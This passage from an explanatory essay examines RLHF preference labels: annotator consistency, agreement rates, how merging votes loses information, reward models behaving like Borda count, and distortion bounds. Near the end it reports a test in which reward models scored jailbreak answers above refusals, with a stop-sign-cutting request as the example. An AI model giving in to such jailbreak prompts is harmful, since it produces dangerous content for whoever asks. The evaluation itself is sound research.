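p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which matches the repeat test result. Choices that change about a third of the time can therefore come from people who choose one answer four times out of five.

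But the same 68% could arise in another way. Suppose people have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%. They will repeat all of the firm choices and, by chance, half of the random ones, which gives 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. A third showing wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because under both, people would choose the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. The explanations differ only from the fourth showing, when people would have chosen the same answer every time in 44% of cases under this explanation and 41% under the other.

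Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. They object that a random-utility model doesn't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a habit unrelated to the answer's quality. How much this matters depends on whether the habit biases all annotators in the same direction.

Suppose only four of the ten annotators who compared the headache answers have an opinion, all in favour of the brief answer, and the other six choose at random. On average, three of the six will choose the brief answer, which produces the same seven-to-three vote and gap of 0.85 as before. The reward model then scores the right answer higher, but the scores don't show that everyone with an opinion agreed. Now suppose the six always choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The vote becomes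 four to six, and the longer answer scores ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41 higher. Adding more annotators with the same habits would only make the reward model's wrong result more certain.

In the PluriHarms data, some differences between a person's ratings of similar requests nearly cancel out when averaged across people, and others don't. For two similar questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65. Ghafouri and colleagues considered these requests equivalent and attribute the gap to wording. However, one asked how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximise power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. Some annotators may have thought the second request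 less dangerous.

Inattention is another possible explanation. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 91 and then 50 to an answer that merely repeated the user's words, which suggests that they hadn't read it properly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) offers some support for both explanations. Researchers recorded how people read pairs of answers and found that annotators who agreed with each other reread more, as expected if care improves the labels. But annotators who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed more often. They were evidently paying attention, so they may have had trouble deciding.

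### Testing the labels

The simplest check is to show annotators some pairs again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't simply repeat an answer they remember. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but this gives only a rough estimate of how often someone agrees with herself. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose long-run rate is 70% could easily score from 50% to 90%. With 100 repeats per annotator, as in their cost example, the range narrows to about 61–79%.

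A developer can also reverse the order of the two answers to catch people who favour whichever comes first. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then after a delay rated some pairs again in the opposite order. Across 24 repeats for each of three kinds of similarity, no rating changed by more than one point. This shows that crowdsourced ratings can be stable when the question is clear, but preferences may be less stable, since judging similarity is probably easier than deciding which answer is better.

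Rewording a question tests whether an annotator's judgment depends on the wording, but only if both versions mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as an equivalent pair. An annotator could reasonably call a racist joke harmful but not dangerous, and the test would count her answers as inconsistent.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a consistency test that doesn't require annotators to judge anything twice. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. The three choices can turn out in eight ways, and only two of those are inconsistent, so an annotator who chose at random would pass three times out of four. The test is also useless for data like InstructGPT's, because an annotator who puts all the answers into one ranking can't be inconsistent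 in this way.

Some influences on annotators may persist when they repeat their comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under prolonged stress may start to reward different answers, and that colleagues working in the same conditions may shift together. A repeat the next day would then reproduce the shift. No data yet support this hypothesis, and most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare answers.

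Developers can remove labels that fail or give them less weight, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether either improves the reward model. A strict filter would favour annotators who follow simple rules, such as always choosing the shorter answer, because they will pass the repeat, reversal and transitivity tests perfectly. An annotator who weighs safety against brevity will sometimes change her mind.

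For the same reason, these tests can't detect an annotator who has her own meaning for a word. If she takes "helpful" to mean comforting, she can choose the more comforting answer every time, in either order and after any delay. Her labels record a real preference, but not the one the developer asked about. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how different groups respond to the same items and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. The full programme would roughly double the cost of annotation. Interviewers would do better to ask annotators what "helpful" means than why they made a particular choice, since in 42 of Wu's 200 justifications the annotator defended an answer they had just rejected.

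## What is lost when disagreeing labels are merged?

Annotators may disagree with one another even if each would repeat all their own choices. A developer with several labels for one comparison then has to decide what goes into the dataset, and no one can reverse that decision unless the original labels still exist.

### What an agreement rate can show

Developers often report how much their annotators disagree as a raw agreement rate, the share of judgments on which two people choose the same answer. The best-known figures measure different things:

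| Project | Who agreed with whom | Answers to choose from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Four | About 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers with hired annotators | Four | 46% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired annotators with each other | Two | 72% |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Annotators who produced the training labels | Four to nine, ranked | 72.6% |
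| InstructGPT | Annotators who produced no training labels | Four to nine, ranked | 77.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | Two | About 63% |

The last figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It is based on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

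Later papers often omit these distinctions. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) lists the 63% as agreement between crowdworkers. *TaP* (2025) cites the Anthropic and InstructGPT papers for a 60–75% range of agreement among human annotators, although one of them measured something else and the other reports a figure above the range. *DMoERM* (2024) gives the same range and includes Ziegler and colleagues' 60%, which was for choices among four options. With two options, 60% would be only ten points above chance.

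Even a correctly quoted agreement rate gives little information about any particular comparison. In the seven-to-three vote on the headache answers, the ten annotators form 45 pairs, and only 24 of those pairs agree. That is 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the brief answer won clearly. An average of 73% could mean that every comparison in a dataset splits about 84 to 16, or that 46% of comparisons are unanimous and the other 54% are evenly split. A majority vote would be a fair summary of the first dataset, but in the second it would pick a winner for more than half of the comparisons even though the annotators were evenly split on them.

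High agreement can mislead too. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Their kappa was 0, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree that often by chance. This result doesn't show whether they would agree about a bad item.

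### Four ways to merge seven against three

| Rule | What enters the dataset | Best-fitting gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for the brief answer | No finite value |
| Averaging | A share of 0.7 for the brief answer | 0.85 |
| Full-consensus filtering | Nothing | Depends entirely on other comparisons |
| Keeping every label | Seven labels and three labels, ideally with each annotator's identity | 0.85 |

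The overview *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that developers usually merge labels by majority vote, sometimes giving extra weight to annotators they consider reliable. In the headache case, a seven-to-three split then produces the same label as a unanimous vote. The three dissenting labels would have held the gap at 0.85. Without them, the loss falls from 0.357 at that gap to 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The size of the gap then depends on how long training lasts and on what the same network has to learn from other comparisons.

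Averaging keeps the proportion, so the best gap is again 0.85. However, it treats seven votes out of ten the same as 700 out of 1,000. With only ten votes, a 70% result is compatible with support anywhere from about 35% to 93% in the population the annotators came from.

Full-consensus filtering drops the comparison. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used this rule to build a "golden set" of pairs on which all three annotators agreed. This makes sense for checking whether an AI judge gets clear cases right, but a reward model trained only on such pairs would have no examples of people disagreeing about warnings and brevity. With few annotators, the filter also lets contested pairs through. If only three of the ten had judged the headache answers, 36 of the 120 possible trios would have been unanimous, and one of those trios is the three people who chose the cautious answer.

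Keeping every label gives the reward model the same target as averaging, but it also lets the developer see who disagreed. Suppose a question about cough medicine also splits the ten annotators seven to three. If the same three people chose the cautious answer both times, they probably have a consistent view about medical advice, but if three different people did, wavering is a more likely explanation. Both questions average 0.7 in either case. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares, so no method can recover who wanted what without the annotators' identities.

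Recording only which answer won also discards how strongly the annotator preferred it. Anthropic's researchers left out comparisons that annotators had marked with the weakest preference, then gave all the others equal weight. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether preference strength is informative, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators mark how much better one answer is. It hid one annotator's judgment and looked at comparisons where the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer. The more strongly they favoured it, the more likely the hidden judgment was to match theirs.

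Having one annotator per comparison, as InstructGPT mostly did, loses the most information about a single pair, but over many similar pairs it can preserve more disagreement than a majority vote. If 30% of annotators prefer cautious answers, 100 such comparisons with one randomly chosen annotator each will produce about 30 cautious labels, and a reward model can learn from these that opinion is split. If eleven annotators judge each comparison and the majority decides, only about 8 cautious labels will remain, because voting removes minority opinions just as effectively as it removes mistakes.

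### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines annotator disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged.

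They then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted them by cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |
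| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and much less from annotator error. The disagreement in the table is hard to explain by carelessness alone. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other about those causes (a kappa of about 0.6). When one answer is long and the other short, disagreement will look like a dispute about length whether or not the annotators care about length.

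The finding about reward models doesn't depend on this classification. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every label, and tested whether the models gave contested pairs smaller gaps than agreed ones. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A score of 0.5 means the gaps distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones no better than chance.

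| Bradley-Terry reward model trained on | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |

All four scores are slightly below 0.5, so the reward models separated contested answers about as strongly as agreed ones. This is surprising for the models trained on every label, since the training formula favors smaller gaps for split votes. Keeping every label made these models less confident on contested and agreed pairs alike. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model's average probability for its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. To do better, a model has to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people, which these models had not learned to do.

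A model could learn at least some of that information. When Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the average and spread of possible rewards for each answer, AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref, which is still far from reliable detection. The model picked the preferred answer about as often as before.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that training on vote shares produces smaller gaps than training on majority labels. Which method worked better depended on the data and the test. With MultiPref data, one model scored higher on RewardBench when trained on majority labels than on vote shares (75.9% against 71.7%), but lower on a test of people's everyday preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). RewardBench questions are usually meant to have one correct answer. With HelpSteer3 data, training on vote shares gave higher scores on both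 tests. Fang and colleagues also add rough ratings of each answer on its own to distinguish nearly equal answers from divisive ones, though AI models supplied those ratings in their experiments.

Research on offensive language also suggests that keeping every label preserves disagreement in the data, but that a model trained on those labels may still not learn where people disagree. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, training on vote shares moved predictions towards the middle of the scale. This brought them closer to the annotators on disputed comments and further away on undisputed ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gave a hate-speech model a separate output for each annotator and averaged the outputs. On disputed posts, the average still matched the majority label about 70% of the time.

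### When both answers are acceptable

When an annotator picks the better of two answers, the label doesn't record whether they would have accepted both. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants instead marked each answer as acceptable or not. The study used 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers from different AI models, and three participants judged them. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more of the three judges accepted each of at least two answers. Keeping only the most approved answer would discard the other answers that most judges accepted. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted an answer giving pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

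Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner hides support for several valid points of view. But someone can accept several answers and still always prefer one of them. The participants never said which answer they liked best, so the study can't show that choosing one winner misrepresents their preferences. An ordinary reward model also gives the runner-up a score, which may be only slightly lower than the winner's, rather than discarding it.

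The 79% is also about what one would expect from generous judges with no shared points of view. Participants approved 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each approval were an independent event with that probability, an answer would get at least two approvals out of three 72% of the time, and at least two of the three answers would do so on 80% of prompts. Other results fit this simple model almost as well:

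| Result | Observed | Expected from independent approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-approved answers | 79% | 80% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously approved answers | 21% | 18% |
| Prompts with no single most approved answer | 41% | 46% |

The 79% therefore mainly reflects how readily people said "acceptable", and would probably have been lower if the researchers had asked for "good". Participants wrote a reason for each rating, and some of the reasons are specific to local culture, which suggests they weren't answering at random. The models' answers may also have been too similar to represent different views. Chua and colleagues intended one answer to agree, one to disagree and one to stay neutral, but the models often hedged on sensitive prompts.

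The study's more modest point holds. In the headache example, the seven-to-three vote could mean that all ten annotators would accept either answer, or that the three who chose the cautious answer think the brief one is dangerous. To find out which, a developer has to ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable as well as which one they prefer.

### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers have long treated disagreement as error. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) traces this approach to statistical models from 1979 that estimate one true label along with each annotator's reliability. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues instead that when a case is truly uncertain, a model should learn the spread of labels.

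Some of the evidence that disagreement comes from error is weaker than it looks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting could have corrected mistakes, but agreement would also rise if 84% of people simply preferred one summary, because a majority of three would match a random researcher more often than a single annotator would. Researchers on the project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with 65–80% on others. This is better evidence of error, because the researchers presumably pointed out things that others had missed, although they may also have given way to each other.

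Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when one label covered both helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, so part of the original disagreement was probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Annotators may also disagree because each person's own judgments are inconsistent. In the small repeat test described earlier, people agreed with themselves 68% of the time, no more often than different annotators agreed with each other in the summary and InstructGPT projects. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that every split vote reflects a clash of values.

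A difference between groups of annotators also doesn't prove that the groups want different things. In MultiPref, two screened experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally. Some of these reversals could be chance, because when four interchangeable people split two against two, the split falls exactly between the groups a third of the time. Jha also found that, despite these disagreements, six AI models ranked in the same order whichever group did the judging, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the individual labels are interchangeable.

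Merging labels into one verdict is justified when people would accept the same answer after checking, and when annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. A question about whether a painkiller dose is safe meets the first condition. The second can fail even on factual questions. Anthropic's researchers noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. If most annotators don't click the link, the majority vote will favor the bad answer, and the one person who did click will look unreliable.

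Disagreement is informative when the same people consistently dissent in the same direction, when they keep their view after being asked again and after discussion, and when the developer wants to know what people think. If the three annotators who chose the cautious headache answer had misread the dose in the brief one, pointing this out would change their minds, but it wouldn't if they want any medical advice to come with warnings. To distinguish a mistake from a preference, a developer needs to know who gave each label and be able to ask them again. Public datasets often don't show who gave each label. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were originally released with only merged labels, and Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to get the individual ones.

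## Whose preferences does a single reward represent?

Training one reward model on many annotators' labels combines their preferences, even if the developer never merges votes on the same comparison. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator, so there were few votes to merge, but a single reward model learned from everyone's labels. It gives an answer the same score no matter who asked the question. How the model fits the labels determines how much each annotator's preferences count.

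### What one score assumes

The Bradley-Terry model is a reasonable description of one person. Suppose she values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and write u(A) for the value she puts on A. She chooses A over B with probability

σ(κ × (u(A) − u(B)))

where κ is her choice sharpness, or how reliably she picks the answer she values more. If she values A 0.1 above B, she picks A 73% of the time at κ = 10 and 95% of the time at κ = 30. (Most of the papers below write β for this quantity.)

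A reward model applies the same formula to everyone at once, with κ absorbed into the scores. That takes several further assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens in a mixed population |
|---|---|
| Everyone puts the same value on each answer | False by definition |
| Everyone has the same sharpness | Careful and careless annotators differ |
| The log odds for A over B and B over C add up to the log odds for A over C | Can fail even if each person's choices follow the formula |
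| Preferences never go round in a circle | Can fail even if nobody's own preferences do |

To see how the third can fail, suppose half the annotators score A two points above B and B two points above C, with κ already included, while the other half are indifferent and choose at random. A then beats B in 69% of comparisons, and B beats C in 69%. A single set of scores that fits those two results predicts that A will beat C 83% of the time. The real figure is 74%, because the indifferent half pick A only half the time, however good it is. The fourth can fail when three people rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no single set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

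Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator was following. In HH-RLHF, for instance, some annotators picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model still has to give one score, so it must average over the hidden context, and the three researchers worked out how it does this.

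### The fitted scores follow a voting rule

Their theorem says that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can set each score freely. It goes roughly like this:

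1. Training stops at the scores with the lowest loss, where raising or lowering any one score slightly makes no improvement.
2. For each answer, this condition works out to an equation. The wins that the scores predict for it, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins.
3. Now suppose that A wins more often overall than B, but the model gives A a score no higher than B's. The model then predicts that A does no better than B against any other answer, and wins at most half of their direct comparisons. So A's predicted total can't be higher than B's.
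4. By step 2 the predicted totals equal the actual totals, and A's actual total is higher. This is a contradiction, so A must have the higher score.

(Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, so that a solution exists even for an answer that never loses. The argument still works.)

The result can go against a clear majority. Suppose the ten annotators in the headache example now rank four answers: the original two, a question about what the person has already taken, and a bare instruction to see a doctor. Seven annotators rank the brief answer first, followed by the cautious one, the question and the instruction. The other three think the brief answer is dangerous, so they rank it last and keep the others in the same order.

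| Answer | Against brief | Against cautious | Against question | Against instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cautious | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Question | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| Instruction | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

When the annotators compare only two answers, the brief one scores 0.85 higher than the cautious one. When two more answers are added, the cautious answer scores about 0.27 higher than the brief one, although seven of the ten annotators still prefer the brief one. All ten prefer the cautious answer to both new ones, and those extra wins outweigh its loss to the brief answer.

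That may be a sensible outcome, since nobody ranks the cautious answer below second. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards annotators who misreport their preferences. If two of the seven rank the cautious answer last when they actually think it second best, its average falls to 63% and the brief answer wins. Ordinary contractors have little reason to do this, but volunteers who care how a model talks about politics might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides and everyone else's preferences are ignored.

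DPO has the same problem, even though it uses no reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's policy also follows Borda count.

### The choice of pairs changes the winner

The theorem applies only when annotators compare every pair equally often. A ranking of four answers meets this condition because it includes each of the six pairs once. But a developer might reasonably collect more comparisons between the two leading answers. In the headache example, the brief answer regains first place once annotators compare it with the cautious one more than one and a half times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, even though no one's preferences have changed. This happens because the scores can't fit every result, and training reduces errors on common pairs even when that increases errors on rare ones.

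Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model scores one answer at a time, so its score can only measure how well the answer does against the answers it was usually compared with in the data. If the answers in the data change, the scores change too, even with unlimited labels. So when developers collect new comparisons as the policy improves, an old reward model and a new one may score the same answer differently, even if the annotators are the same.

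If all annotators shared one set of values and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the choice of pairs would only affect how quickly the model learned the right scores. When their values differ, the choice also affects which scores it learns. The researcher who picks the pairs therefore has some influence over whose preferences the scores most reflect, probably without intending it.

### Strength of preference can disappear

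Voting rules count how many people prefer an answer, but often ignore how much they care. Bradley-Terry labels carry some information about strength of preference, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If 60% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, a majority prefers A even though B has the higher average value. The average is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 for B.

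Suppose everyone has the same sharpness. The majority choose A with probability σ(0.1κ), and the minority choose it with probability σ(−κ).

| κ | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | All choices for A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% | −0.31 |
| 10 | 73% | Almost none | 44% | −0.25 |
| 30 | 95% | Almost none | 57% | +0.29 |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 60% | +0.41 |

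At κ = 10 the reward ranks B, which has the higher average value, above A. The ranking switches at about κ = 16, and at κ = 30 A is ranked higher, so more reliable choosing has made the result worse. The majority only slightly prefer A, and at κ = 10 their labels reflect this because they choose B more than a quarter of the time. At κ = 30 they choose A nearly every time, and their labels look just like those of people who care a great deal.

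Quality control that trains annotators to be consistent, or drops those who waver, raises κ. It removes careless mistakes, but also the only sign in the labels that an annotator's preference was weak.

Calling A the worse result assumes that average value is the right standard. By majority rule, A should win at any κ, so the reward at κ = 10 is wrong. If annotators have the authority Coyne describes, a developer might well prefer majority rule. Averaging also assumes that a value of 1 means as much to one person as to another, which no set of comparisons can establish. It also gives more influence to people who feel strongly, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous when the strongest preferences are extreme.

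Still, ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is clearly harmful in some cases. One example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a few seconds, while some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

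The reward model does rank answers by average value when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary differences in taste, or random slips, might come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because people disagree about it far more than about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average values, even from unlimited data.

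### How large can the loss be?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify this limit. For a given population, they divide the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve by the average value of the policy that a training method produces from unlimited comparisons. A method's distortion is the largest this ratio can get across all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the example above, at κ = 30, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9.

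They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

which is very close to κ/2 unless κ is small. The proof constructs a population in which the labels are useless. Here is a version with κ = 10. About 4.8% of people value A at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and all other answers at 0.01. The few who love A choose it almost every time, and the many who slightly dislike it choose it 47.5% of the time. Together they make every comparison an even split. A is worth five times as much on average as any other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, and with many answers a guess will almost certainly miss it.

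Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. For large κ, their results are approximately:

| Method | No limit on leaving the reference model | Policy must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| Nash learning | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between κ and κ²/4 | Can grow exponentially with κ |

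One suggested way to estimate κ is from how often a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one. If that happens 1% of the time, κ = ln 99, or about 4.6. The best possible guarantee is then a factor of 2.34, so Nash learning would always achieve at least 43% of the best average value.

The exponential result for RLHF depends on an unlucky choice of pairs. Suppose annotators almost always compare A and B with a popular third answer, C, and hardly ever with each other. The scores of A and B then depend on how each does against C. A tiny minority who love B can give it slightly more wins against C than A gets, because the majority like A a little but still prefer C. The policy could avoid harm by choosing C, but if the reference model almost never writes C, the penalty for leaving the reference model forces a choice between A and B, and the policy picks B. If developers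 can choose pairs in any way, rather than drawing the two answers independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attribute the exponential distortion to that mismatch rather than to RLHF itself. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Oko and colleagues found that if RLHF limits how extreme the rewards can be, and the compared answers come from the reference model, distortion grows only in proportion to κ, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, it grows in proportion to κ times a measure of how far apart the two sources of answers are. InstructGPT's annotators mostly compared answers from models much like its reference model, so the exponential case probably didn't apply there. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers has less reason to rule that case out.

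Distortion describes the worst possible population, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. The ratio can also be large when the absolute loss is small. In the even-split example, missing A lowers average value by a factor of five, but only from about 0.048 to 0.0095 on a scale up to 1. The example with A and B had a larger loss, 0.34, even though its ratio was less than 2.

A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. With the four headache answers, Nash learning would always give the brief one, because it wins every direct vote. RLHF without a penalty would always give the cautious one. Suppose the seven value the brief answer at 1 and the cautious one at 0.9, while the three value them at 0 and 1. Average value is then 0.70 under Nash learning and 0.93 under RLHF. The extra answers let the three show how much they disliked the brief answer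 by ranking it last. Borda count uses this information, which a series of majority votes ignores.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Each person chooses the coffee they rated higher, with ties broken at random. Because these simulated choices contain no errors, κ is infinite and so is the guaranteed bound. But Nash learning's measured distortion averaged only 1.28, even for whichever of six groups it served worst. The result shows that a real population can be far from the worst case, although four coffees aren't much like the answers a language model can write.

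### What two-way choices can't reveal

When each person gives only one anonymous comparison, a developer can't tell from the labels whether there are two camps, because very different populations can produce the same vote shares. A developer who could tell would at least be able to learn a separate set of scores for each camp.

Two populations can split 50–50 on every pair of answers and still have different preferences. In the first, half the people rank three answers A-B-C and the other half rank them C-B-A, so there are two opposed camps and B is an obvious compromise. In the second, people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, so there are no opposed camps and no obvious compromise. Collecting more pairwise labels of the same kind will never distinguish the two populations.

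Asking each person to rank all three answers would reveal the difference between the two populations. B comes second for everyone in the first population and for a third of people in the second. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this line of argument to Chidambaram and colleagues.

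Linking a person's separate comparisons can also help. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second only a third of them do. InstructGPT's rankings contain these links, but the standard loss treats each ranking as a collection of separate pairs. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons per person don't improve the worst-case guarantee of either RLHF or Nash learning. To benefit from the extra comparisons, a method would have to use the links between them.

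Rankings wouldn't settle what a split vote means. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split reflects lasting differences between people, or whether annotators who were forced to choose would have given an answer such as "about the same". If annotators can't record a tie, a 50–50 split could mean that two groups have opposite preferences or that the population has no preference.

Developers can also ask how strongly each annotator prefers an answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes training losses that give strong preferences more weight or require a wider gap between the two answers' scores. In the example with A and B at κ = 30, counting each "much better" three times as much as a "slightly better" would make the reward favour B again, provided the minority reported their strong preference. But one person's "much better" may be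 another's "slightly better", and annotators who want more influence can exaggerate.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide range is a sign that the answer's score may depend on who judges it or which instructions they follow.

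They tested this on HH-RLHF, without giving the reward model information about which labels were about helpfulness and which were about harm. Using jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, they measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
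|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harm | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "cautious" versions judge an answer by the score that only 1% of its predicted scores fall below. On a request for a Wikipedia-style article about tools for cutting down a stop sign, for instance, the model gave the harmful answer a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the cautious rule ranked the refusal higher.

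Learning the range alone did not reduce the problem. Both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did until the researchers added the cautious rule. That rule is a designer's decision to let the most negative judgments prevail. It lowered the average-and-spread model's accuracy on helpfulness by two points and did not lower the other model's. The rule makes sense for jailbreaks, but on a political question it would favour whichever answer offended the fewest people, which may often be the least informative one.

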